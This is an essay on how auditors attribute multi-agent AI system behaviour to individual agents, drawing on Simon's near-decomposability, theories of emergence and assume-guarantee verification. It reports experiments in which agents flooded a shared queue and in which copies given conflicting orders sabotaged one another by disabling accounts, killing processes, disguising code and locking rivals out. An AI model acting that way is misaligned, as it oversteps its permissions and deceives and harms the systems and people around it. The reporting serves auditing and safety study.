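# Attributing the Behaviour of Multi-Agent AI Systems to Their Components

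## What it means to attribute a group's behaviour to its members

In the study of multi-agent AI systems, attribution means tracing the behaviour of a group of AI agents to particular agents, particular steps, or the agents' effects on one another. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, and a group can produce results that nobody saw when testing its members individually. Attribution matters most to auditors, the people inside or outside a company who judge whether a system is safe to use and work out what happened when it fails.

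Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a small example. Researchers asked a number of agents to manage job queues for a computer system with finite bandwidth. Programs submit computing tasks, or jobs, to such a queue, and the system accepts them when it has room. The agents had no other means of coordinating, and they soon set up background programs that asked the system 30 times a second to take their jobs. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

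Someone who asks to "attribute" this outcome could want to know whether tests on one agent could have predicted it, what explains it, or which agent, if any, is responsible.

### Three questions about a flooded queue

If a tester had given one agent the queue to itself, the agent might have polled just as fast, but its jobs would have gone through, and a tester who checked only that would have passed it. A more careful tester would have multiplied the agent's polling rate by the number of agents and compared the result with the system's capacity. That estimate is reliable only if an agent polls at the same rate alone as it does alongside others. If agents speed up when others crowd them out, the tester has to simulate the crowding by rejecting most of the agent's requests and watching how it responds. Anthropic reported neither a test of a single agent on the queue nor the number of agents,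 so it is unclear whether anyone could have predicted this flood.

Anthropic's explanation is that the agents are too similar. Agents with the same model, similar instructions and similar software tend to act the same way even when they have many options, so if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Other experiments in the series support this. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same moment created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Similarity may not be the only cause, however. If asking more often improves an agent's chance of getting a job accepted, even very different agents have a reason to do so, and these agents had no channel for agreeing on a slower rate. Running the experiment again with a mixture of models, and separately with a message board, would help to separate the causes. Anthropic proposes a forum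 as a possible remedy, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

Responsibility is harder to assign. If all the agents polled at about the same rate, removing any one of them would have left the queue nearly as crowded, and no agent's conduct stands out. An investigator might reasonably hold whoever built the queue without a limit on requests responsible instead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, allows for this. It defines attribution as assigning causal responsibility to "the agents and principals whose actions produced" the outcome, where a principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. It also warns that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

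In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, no copy knew of the others. Over four hours, the agents turned to sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that killed competing processes in a loop, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Many runs ended when one agent locked the others out. A record of the run would identify the agent responsible for the lockout, but the explanation for the conflict is that the researchers had given the agents contradictory orders. A test of one agent with one order would presumably have shown an ordinary rewrite, since no other agent would have been working against it.

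The explanation depends on what is being explained. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The orders explain why there was a conflict at all, but how it ended depended largely on the choice of model.

Writers on the subject often mean only one of these things by attribution. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses the word for finding which agent, tool or message caused a violation, which is a question about responsibility. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), raises a problem of explanation instead. When a group does better or worse than expected, the cause may be the collaboration itself, the turn-taking rules, the wording of the role prompts, or the extra computation that several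 agents use. An auditor who identifies the agent at fault may therefore still not know why the group failed, and finding no agent at fault does not show that the outcome was unforeseeable.

### Agents, groups and traces

Van Duijn and colleagues divide an agent into a language model, which takes in and produces text, and a harness. The harness is ordinary code around the model that builds its prompts, runs the tools it calls and feeds back the results. Together, the model and harness repeat a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the result. Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. The same design can run many times, and each running copy counts as a separate agent because it builds up its own context.

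A group consists of the agents and everything through which they affect one another. One agent interacts with another when it sends a message, edits a file that the other will later read, or uses up a resource that the other needs. The last two happen through the shared environment, which is anything that several agents can read or change, such as a codebase, a market or a calendar. In Anthropic's experiment, the queue was the shared environment, and the agents interfered with one another without exchanging messages.

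An auditor has to distinguish interaction between agents from similarity in their behaviour. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name need not have influenced one another, because their shared model and prompt were a common cause. The distinction matters for repairs because cutting the channels between agents does not prevent a mistake that each would make on its own.

The main evidence in any investigation is the trace, a record of each agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and messages during a run. In *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic's engineers describe a product that searches the web. Users complained that its agents were "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not tell whether the agents had written bad queries, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. Once the engineers recorded full traces, they could diagnose the failures and fix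 them. They also note that agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, so a trace records only one of the many ways a run could have gone from the same start.

### Common arrangements

Anthropic's search product has an orchestrator, or lead agent, that divides a task among subagents and assembles their findings. The lead agent writes a plan, saves it to memory and starts several subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel. An investigator can naturally trace the system's behaviour by following the instructions sent to the subagents and the findings they return. In an early version, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each had interpreted its instructions sensibly, and the engineers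 traced the wasted work to the instructions themselves. They taught the lead agent to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries. They also found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved, so a tester who has approved the subagents cannot assume they will still behave acceptably after the lead agent is edited.

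Other groups have no leader. Anthropic used 45 agents to search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all received the same prompt and could coordinate on a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which submissions were new and valid. Any post on a forum may influence any agent that reads it later, so the number of possible causal paths grows quickly. The agents also changed as they worked, building tools for themselves and coming to specialise in particular kinds of flaw despite their identical prompts.

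In a market, agents pursue separate and often conflicting goals. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents acted as sellers. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and Anthropic instructed each to maximise its own profit. Sellers can respond to one another's listed prices even if they never exchange a message. Outside the laboratory, the sellers may belong to different companies, and then no single investigator holds all the traces. Reid and colleagues observe that visibility between organisations then depends on agreements between them.

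Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. Coding assistants were an exception because they start worker agents for parts of a task. Many customer-service systems passed a query from one agent to the next, but only one agent was active at a time, which left little room for interaction. However, agents serving different employees came into contact by accident in shared documents, calendars and codebases. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate contact of this kind, in which several people's agents share a computing budget or a group food order. They describe these settings as understudied.

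The largest groups are far bigger than any of these. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached its result about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work took 2.7 million messages, about 500 a minute, and roughly 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. A person reading one message every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than ten months to read them all. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. At that cost, it is hardly practical to rerun the whole effort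 without one agent to see whether that agent mattered.

Success needs attributing as much as failure does. The proof is a hard case because a trace of the winning group alone would omit much of what contributed to it. OpenAI staff encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then used the company's coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. They also gave the agents a smaller group's solution to a related problem, and replaced the underlying model with a better-trained version partway through the work.

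### What tests of single models leave out

Most safety work on language models concerns one model and one user. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) call the usual methods "pointwise" because they govern how one instance responds to one input. An auditor can use these methods to establish that each model refuses dangerous requests and keeps secrets, and still learn little about how the models behave together. For example, if several agents may each disclose a harmless part of a confidential record, someone can reconstruct the record by combining their outputs, even though every agent respected its own limit. The paper offers a framework rather than an experiment, so it establishes that such failures are possible in principle but not how often they occur.

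Others have reached similar conclusions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes some multi-agent risks as "entirely absent when agents operate individually". Reid and colleagues conclude that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, and that we should analyse the system as a whole, including the links between its agents. Philosophers would call some of these outcomes emergent, a word with a weaker and a stronger sense.

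Tests of single agents can still be useful. Reid and colleagues also point out that many group failures start as one agent's failure, then spread or grow as agents interact. The habit of polling 30 times a second belongs to individual agents, and a tester who knew to look for it might well have found it in one. But it is hard to know what to look for, because testers have no reason to record a habit that does no harm in a single agent.

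Testing the whole group has its own problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming, or deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, as particularly difficult with several agents. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security research, says that evaluators often show that a group fails without isolating what the interaction between agents contributed, and that traces are rarely enough to diagnose the cause.

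An auditor should therefore first ask whether the system can be divided into parts that can be studied separately. If it can, the auditor can try to prove that the whole is safe because its parts are, or to predict the group's behaviour from tests on single agents. If it cannot, the auditor has to run the group, compare it with a suitable baseline and measure the information the agents hold only jointly. If a run fails, the auditor can search the trace for the responsible agent and step. When several agents contributed, the auditor also needs a rule for dividing responsibility for the outcome among them. Tests for hidden coordination come next, and systems already in use come last because investigators can seldom choose the conditions or repeat the run.

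## Deciding whether the system can be taken apart

An auditor can study a system in parts if each part behaves in the group much as it does alone. Few real systems meet that condition exactly, so the auditor has to work out how far a system departs from it, for which behaviours, and over how long. Philosophers and systems theorists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, and an auditor can use several of their criteria as tests.

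### Weak links over short and long runs

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon observed that complex systems often consist of subsystems whose parts interact strongly with one another and only weakly with anything outside. He called such systems nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period it is affected by the others only through their aggregate behaviour.

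Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room will have an almost even temperature after several hours, and from then on an observer needs only one thermometer per room. The rooms will still differ from one another, but after several days the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

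Agents that read one another's work can also behave this way. Suppose four agents are estimating how many days a software project will take. A1 and A2 form one team, and B1 and B2 form another. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of all four. Each row of this invented influence matrix gives one agent's weights.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
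| **A2** | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

If the agents start with estimates of 10, 30, 60 and 100 days, their estimates change as follows.

| After round | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 19.2 | 23.2 | 74.8 | 82.8 |
| 3 | 23.4 | 23.5 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| 17 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
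| 100 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

The gap between two teammates shrinks to a fifth of its size each round, because 0.59 − 0.39 = 0.20. The gap between the two teams' averages shrinks by only 4% each round, because each team gives a weight of 0.98 to itself and 0.02 to the other, and 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If team A ran alone, its agents would converge on 20 days. In the full group, they are about 3.5 days away from that after three rounds, which may be close enough, but almost 30 days away after 100 rounds. Whether the teams are "independent" therefore depends on how long the system runs, even though the agents and links stay the same.

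The long run is still fairly simple, because after the first few rounds an auditor can ignore the individual agents and track only each team's average. Team A's next average is 0.98 times its current one plus 0.02 times team B's. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that nearly decomposable systems in general separate in this way, into independent subsystems and an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of this approximation to several factors, including the maximum coupling between subsystems. An auditor should therefore look for the strongest link between two teams, which a low average coupling can hide.

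These results are mostly about linear systems, in which doubling an influence doubles its effect. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) found similar long-run behaviour in one class of nonlinear economic models, but that result may not extend to language models. *Simon on complexity* (Understanding Society, 2013) points out that nonlinear causation is a problem for near-decomposability. For example, an agent might ignore 99 messages from another team and then act on the hundredth because it contains an administrator's password. Treating the teams as separate would be a mistake, even though the average influence of those messages is tiny. A matrix for real agents should therefore record the largest plausible effect of each link as well as the average.

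Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, but he admitted that we might fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack this structure. Designers of AI systems have more control over structure. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies Simon's idea to language-model agents. It argues that the way to make a group reliable is to design its structure (which agents receive which information and how the group combines its outputs) rather than to train each agent better. If that is right, a developer can design a system to be nearly decomposable, and an auditor can ask for evidence that it is.

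### Token counts and joint decisions

We may be able to break down one property of a group into its members' contributions, but not another. The philosopher William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions that a property must meet to be a mere aggregate of the parts' properties. We test each condition by changing the parts or their arrangement in some way and checking whether the property survives. Suppose nine agents review a change to a program and vote on whether to accept it. We can then compare two properties of the group, the total number of tokens it used and the quality of its decision.

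One condition is that swapping parts doesn't change the result being explained. The token total in the record of a finished run meets this condition, because it is the same whichever agent wrote which comment. But if the agents speak in turn, their decision may depend on whether the most careful reviewer speaks first or last.

Another is that adding or removing parts changes only the size of the property. Removing one agent lowers the token total by that agent's share, but it also leaves eight voters, who may tie and reach no decision.

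The property must also stay the same when the components are regrouped. Total token use does, because adding up tokens by team and then adding the team totals gives the same sum. But regrouping can change the outcome of a majority vote. Suppose four of the nine agents want to reject the change. In a single vote, they lose five to four. If the nine are split into three committees of three, with two objectors on each of two committees, those two committees vote to reject and the change fails by two committees to one, although no agent has changed its mind.

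Finally, the parts must not help or hinder one another in producing the property. One reviewer may know that a function accepts input from strangers and another that it can delete files, and they can see the danger only by combining what they know. A reviewer may also drop a correct objection because of a confident early comment. Wimsatt's example of cooperation is haemoglobin, whose four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately. Biologists can make this comparison because the lamprey has a haemoglobin with only one unit.

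Very few properties pass all four tests however we divide the system. Mass does, for practical purposes, but even volume does not, because salt and water take up less room mixed than apart. Many other properties pass only because of conditions we have stopped noticing. For example, the total amplification of a chain of ideal amplifiers is the product of their individual amplifications, in any order. Wimsatt points out that this holds only while the amplifiers stay in a single chain and respond in exact proportion to their input. If we wire some of them in parallel, their positions matter. Real amplifiers distort very weak and very strong signals, so their order matters even in a chain.

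Similarly, adding up each agent's tokens reliably gives the total only for a run that has already happened. If a developer swaps two agents and runs the group again, the total may well change, because an agent that receives longer messages may write longer replies. A developer who predicts next month's bill from tests on single agents may therefore get it wrong.

Wimsatt also uses a distinction from the biologist Richard Levins, which helps show how serious a failure is. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, the arrangement of the parts matters, but an engineer can learn everything about each part by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to say what they are. A new group of agents is close to a composed system, but it becomes more like an evolved one as the agents store memories and build tools. Anthropic's bug-hunting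 agents did this when they came to specialise despite having identical prompts. A tester who removes one of those agents and clears its memory is no longer testing the part that was in the group.

### Weak and strong emergence

People often call a property emergent when it depends on how the parts are organised, though some philosophers reserve the word for something rarer. Wimsatt uses it in the common sense and sees no conflict with explaining the property in terms of the parts. For example, an oscillator is not mysterious, even though none of its components oscillates alone.

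C. D. Broad argued in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925) that predicting a whole always takes two separate pieces of information: how the parts behave alone, and the law by which their behaviour combines. He gave the example of two taps filling a tank. If they draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open, so their combined flow may be less than the sum of their flows when each runs alone. If one tap runs hot and the other cold, the volume will change when the water mixes, even though each tap runs as it would alone.

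Broad called a property of a whole emergent if even a "mathematical archangel" with unlimited powers of calculation could not deduce it from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone and in other combinations. A clock's behaviour is not emergent in this sense, because someone who had never seen a clock could predict it from how springs and wheels work together in other machines. Broad thought the properties of silver chloride might be emergent. As far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds and still be unable to work out the properties of silver chloride. Broad did not insist that chemical properties really were emergent, and within a few years physicists had begun to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics.

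Philosophers now call this strong emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He believes consciousness is the only clear case, and many philosophers would dispute even that. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. One of his examples, taken from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. Someone who knew enough about the system could have worked out this limit, even though it looks like a property of the system as a whole.

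*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines emergence without relying on unexpectedness, which depends on the observer. A state of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive in the step before, and a living square survives if two or three were. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living squares, grows irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that travel away across the grid. We know of no better way to find out whether it grows for ever than to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau's claim is about the system rather than human ability, so even a far more powerful calculator would have to go through the steps to work out a weakly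 emergent state, though it would do so faster.

Nora Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that this definition of emergence is too broad. She argues that the state must also be compressible, meaning that it can be described much more briefly than by listing what every part is doing. This matters to auditors, who want to know about patterns such as "the agents are locking one another out" and have little use for the exact wording of a million messages. Other researchers define emergence by the information that parts carry jointly.

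Weak emergence and near-decomposability are different properties. The four averaging agents are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because the gap between the teams after n rounds is 60 × 0.96ⁿ, so anyone can calculate the gap at round 1,000 without simulating the 999 rounds before it. Yet testing team A alone gives the wrong answer for round 100. An auditor may therefore be able to predict the whole system easily even when the teams cannot be analysed separately.

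### Can the whole be a cause?

After Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another, an investigator might say that a culture of distrust had taken hold and that it drove individual agents to attack. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument questions explanations of this kind. In Kim (1999), *Making Sense of Emergence*, the argument runs roughly as follows, with the example changed:

1. The culture of distrust depends entirely on lower-level facts, such as the messages, files and memories that the agents have at the time.
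2. To cause an attack, the culture has to cause the lower-level events that make up the attack, such as a particular agent running a particular command.
3. The lower-level facts are enough to guarantee the culture, and the culture is supposed to be enough to bring about the command. The lower-level facts are then already enough to bring about the command.
4. The culture therefore has nothing left to do, unless it is the very same thing as those lower-level facts.

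Kim concludes that if emergent properties really are irreducible, they cause nothing. He accepts that large things have effects. A one-kilogram vase that falls from a window does things that none of its molecules could do, since none of them weighs a kilogram. He also accepts that a whole can affect its own parts later on, as when the state of a group at noon influences one of its members at one o'clock. He rejects as incoherent only the idea that a whole makes its parts what they are at that same moment.

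The argument may rule out too much. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether it would make all causation above fundamental physics an illusion, not just causation by minds. If so, genes and computer programs could no more cause anything than cultures of distrust could, and most people would sooner give up one of Kim's premises. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, disputes one of the reasons for step 2. Kim sees a tension between saying that an earlier event caused something and saying that the thing's present parts determine it. When a sculptor makes a block of marble beautiful, for example, both the sculptor's work and the shape of the stone seem to explain the beauty. Campbell thinks the tension is only apparent, since the two explanations need not compete.

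Kim himself allows that we may describe a cause in higher-level terms and that such explanations may be all we need. An auditor can test whether a particular explanation is good without settling the metaphysics. One test is to keep the proportion of hostile messages the same while changing which agents send them and how they are worded. If the remaining agents attack just as often, "distrust" is a useful summary, much like the single thermometer in Simon's room. If the attacks stop when the auditor removes one agent's messages, those messages are a simpler explanation than the system's culture.

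### Whether software can show more than weak emergence

A group of agents would show strong emergence only if its behaviour could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of the model weights, code, prompts, messages and everything that reached the group from outside. It is hard to see how that could happen. An agent computes its next output from its context, and a message from another agent adds text to that context. Broad's law of combination is known here because developers wrote it into the harness. Someone with all this information could run the computation again and get the same behaviour.

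Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but a system built from them can still be simulated. Bedau treats accidental events as external conditions, so the simulation can take the random numbers as input. A group of agents that trades with human customers is harder to simulate, because its behaviour depends on things that no copy of the software contains. In such cases, Wimsatt would widen the boundary of the system, since an explanation that fails for a system may succeed for a larger one that includes its surroundings. If an AI agent were conscious, Chalmers would regard its consciousness as strongly emergent. But he separates emergent qualities from emergent behaviour, and the agent's behaviour might still follow from its computation.

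Nobody can explain in ordinary terms why a large neural network produces one sentence rather than another. This is a limit on our understanding and counts as weak emergence at most. The case for stronger emergence in software is poor.

Tests on isolated agents may still fail to predict the group's behaviour. The phrase "fixed by the parts and their interactions" covers each agent's response to every message it could receive, but a tester sees only a few thousand of those responses. Broad noted that we can describe chemistry in the same way, by saying that silver and chlorine have latent properties that appear only when the two combine. Similarly, an agent may have a settled way of responding to threats from other agents even if it has never received one, and tests that include no threats will not reveal it.

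Both problems with Broad's taps also occur among agents. Two agents that share a limited computing budget are like taps on one pipe, and each may take shortcuts that it would not take alone. A tester can look for this by giving a single agent a tight budget. The hot and cold water are like two agents' edits to a program that pass all their tests separately but break the program when merged. Each agent did exactly what it would have done alone, so more tests on single agents will not help, and the tester has to examine the combination.

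### Drawing the matrix for a real system

Whether the system can be taken apart depends on the property being studied and the length of the run, so an auditor should settle both before drawing a matrix. The matrix for whether a group of agents will leak a customer's records within an hour may look quite different from the one for whether its code will still be maintainable in six months.

The next step is to choose the parts. Wimsatt shows that this choice can determine whether a system passes the swapping test. In a classical model of inheritance, the frequencies of different egg and sperm cells fail the test if we take single genes as the parts, but pass it if we take whole chromosomes. Likewise, although one part per agent is the obvious choice, a coding agent and the reviewer that checks each of its edits may make more sense as one part than as two. An agent's memory should normally belong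 to the same part as the agent.

The auditor can get the planned links from the developer's design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes four common layouts: a supervisor connected to every worker, peers that all talk to one another, a tree of smaller groups, and a "swarm" whose agents hand work to each other along routes that change during the run. A tree is the most likely to be nearly decomposable. With a supervisor, every worker has a strong link to the same agent. Simon had a similar problem in economics, where consumers have strong links to almost every industry, so he gave consumption a special role instead of assigning it to any one block. An auditor can do the same with a supervisor. For a swarm, the auditor needs several matrices because no single one will be accurate for the whole run.

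The design will usually leave out links through the shared environment. In one of Anthropic's coding projects, parallel agents worked in separate containers and claimed tasks by writing small text files to a shared repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the second had to pick another. A chart of messages alone would miss these links, even though each agent's choice of task depended on what the others had written. The easiest way to include them is to give each shared object its own row and column in the matrix. An agent influences the file, and the file influences the next agent to read it. Shared queues, budgets and calendars also belong in the matrix, as do websites that several agents can edit or post on. Agents sometimes find channels that nobody planned, so the list will probably be incomplete.

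Shared model weights also need a row and column. The weights influence every agent that runs on them, but no agent changes them during the run. The auditor should therefore mark these links as common causes, which remain even when two teams have no contact. If the developer later trains the model on the agents' output, the agents also influence the weights, which become a channel like any other over that longer period.

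The auditor then has to measure the strength of the links between agents. Counting messages is a reasonable start, and Simon suggested identifying social groups by how often people interact. But an agent may ignore a hundred status updates and obey one instruction. A better method is to take points in a trace where agent B was about to act, change what agent A had contributed, and run B's next step many times with and without the change. If B deletes a file in 2 runs out of 100 with the original message and 40 out of 100 with the altered one, the link is strong, even if A and B rarely communicate.

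Once the auditor has measured how strongly the agents influence one another, they can look for a natural place to divide the system. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) sorts interactions by order of magnitude, from strongest to weakest. Simon did the same with chemistry. Covalent bonds within a molecule typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds, so a threshold just below the covalent bonds divides matter into molecules. If the influences among agents show a similar gap, a boundary placed there is fairly safe. If their strengths decrease smoothly, any boundary will be arbitrary, and the auditor should probably treat the group as a single system.

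The size of the remaining links shows roughly how long the parts will stay independent. For two equal teams like those in the example, the number of rounds it takes for the gap between their opinions to halve is about 0.35 divided by the weight each team gives to the other. A weight of 0.02 gives 17 rounds, and a weight of 0.002 gives about 170. Real agents do not average their opinions this neatly, so the formula is only a guide to whether a planned run is short or long compared with that time.

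Errors often reveal a boundary in the wrong place. If tests on an isolated team predict its behaviour in the group well for the first hour and then steadily less well, the effects of a weak link are probably accumulating, as they did between the A and B teams. If two supposedly separate teams go wrong at the same times, they may share a channel or a common cause that the matrix omits. Pausing one team is a direct check, because the other should carry on as before if the two are separate. Reading the traces for inputs from sources not on the list is another.

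Sometimes there are no such signs, because the tests remove the interaction. Wimsatt describes biologists who modelled whether natural selection could act on groups as well as on individuals. Their simplifying assumptions suited individuals, but one was equivalent to assuming that groups did not exist, so they found that selection on groups had no significant effect. A tester makes the same mistake by clearing every agent's memory between tests and replacing the other agents with polite scripted replies. To avoid it, at least some tests should start from the memories, files and messages of a real run.

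## Proving that the whole is safe because the parts are

Engineers who design circuits and concurrent programs often verify a system by proving something about each component separately, then showing that these results together imply what they want to know about the system. A proof of this kind for a group of agents would cover every possible run, including those that no tester thought to try. If the developer later replaced one agent, the auditor would have to redo only part of the proof.

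The main complication is that a component behaves well only in suitable surroundings. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) mentions a circuit that is designed for a 0 or a 1 on each input line and may produce nonsense if the voltage is halfway between the two. A component's specification therefore needs an assumption about the component's surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. The pair is called a contract, and proofs that combine contracts use assume–guarantee reasoning.

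In an earlier paper, *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport set out three things to prove:

1. The components' guarantees together imply the guarantee we want for the system.
2. Each component's assumption follows from the other components' guarantees and from what we assume about the outside world.
3. Each component keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds.

If all three are true, the system should keep its guarantee for as long as the outside world behaves as assumed.

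### Two agents with one budget

Suppose a company allows two purchasing agents, A and B, to spend a total of 100 dollars a day, and each agent's contract limits it to 60. Both agents can keep their contracts and still spend 120 dollars between them. Step 3 succeeds for each agent, but step 1 fails, because two limits of 60 do not imply a joint limit of 100. The fault is in the contracts, and there are several ways to rewrite them.

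| Contract | Most the agents can spend | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each spends at most 60 | 120 | Breaks the group limit |
| A spends at most 60 and B at most 40 | 100 | B cannot use money that A leaves unspent |
| Each checks the shared total, then buys if the new total would be at most 100 | 200 | Both may check before either buys |
| Each reserves money in a shared ledger before buying | 100 | The ledger must handle one request at a time |

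The third contract is worse than the original because if both agents see a total of 0 at the same moment, each may spend the full 100. Abadi and Lamport describe the same problem in a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One process copies the other's number and then subtracts the copy from its own, which is correct only if the other number has not changed between the two steps. Abadi and Lamport state this assumption explicitly in the process's contract. In the budget example, the ledger makes the equivalent assumption true by rejecting any reservation that would take the total above 100. The auditor then has to verify the ledger, which is ordinary code, and check that neither agent can buy anything without a reservation.

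*Global Coherence* (2026) studies teams that fail even though every agent is right, and traces these failures to missing state, like the shared total here. In its experiments, changing how the models ran did not remove the failures, but giving the missing state an owner did.

### Guarantees that depend on each other

A might guarantee never to break the limit as long as B has not broken it, while B guarantees the same about A. This reasoning is circular, and whether it works depends on the guarantee. In an example from Abadi and Lamport, one process repeatedly copies d into c and another copies c into d, with both values starting at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is, and the second guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is. When they run together, both values stay at 0.

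Now suppose the first process guarantees that c will eventually be 1, assuming that d will be, and the second guarantees that d will eventually be 1, assuming that c will be. Both processes meet these contracts too, since each would copy a 1 if the other's value became 1. But together they only ever copy zeros, so neither value becomes 1.

The circular argument works for the spending limit because a violation would have to happen at a particular moment. If the agents ever exceeded the limit, one purchase would be the first to do so, and the agent that made it would have broken its guarantee while the other was still keeping its own. That agent's contract rules this out. Verification researchers call a guarantee that something bad never happens a safety property, a narrower meaning than "safety" has elsewhere in AI. A guarantee that something good eventually happens is a liveness property.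 The circular argument can fail for liveness properties because there is no particular moment at which they are first violated. For example, if two agents each guarantee to report a suspicious payment once the other has done so, both can keep their contracts without either reporting it. The simplest remedy is to require one agent to report the payment whether or not the other has.

Contracts must also account for timing. Abadi and Lamport first wrote them in the form "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". They later noticed that a component could misbehave first and still satisfy such a contract, provided its surroundings misbehaved afterwards. For example, A's overspending at ten o'clock would be excused if B overspent at eleven. Their later version requires the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

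A system may be safe even if an auditor cannot complete such a proof. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) showed that several valid circular rules are too weak to prove every true fact about a system. It also gave a circular rule without this weakness, and a way to convert proofs that use it into non-circular ones.

### Secrets and combined abilities

Abadi and Lamport's rule covers guarantees that we can check one run at a time. We usually can't check secrecy this way. For example, if an agent publicly posts the word "even", we can't tell whether it has revealed a secret without knowing what it would have posted if the secret had been different.

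Daryl McCullough's *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988) showed that two systems that are each secure alone can leak confidential information when connected. In a version with agents, A receives confidential messages from clients, and A and B send each other an unpredictable number of confidential messages. When the day ends, each agent publicly posts whether it sent and received an odd or even number of confidential messages in total. A's post alone reveals nothing about its clients, because A might have sent B one message more or one fewer. B's post alone reveals nothing about what B received, for the same reason. However, both agents count every message that passes between them. If they exchange four messages and a client sends one, A posts "odd" and B posts "even". The posts differ exactly when the number of client messages is odd, so anyone who sees different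 posts can tell that at least one client sent a message.

McCullough proposed a stricter condition that still holds when systems that meet it are connected. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed under Selective Interleaving Functions* (1994), John McLean explained that Abadi and Lamport's rule does not apply here because these conditions concern the whole set of possible runs. He also showed that some conditions still hold when information flows one way between components but not when there is feedback, as there is between A and B.

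Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider (2010) named such conditions hyperproperties. For some of them, including simple forms of secrecy, any violation shows up in a pair of runs, so an auditor can run two copies of the system with different secrets and compare what they make public. Making a component more predictable can break a hyperproperty. If a developer made A always exchange exactly four messages with B, for example, A's post alone would reveal whether the number of client messages was odd.

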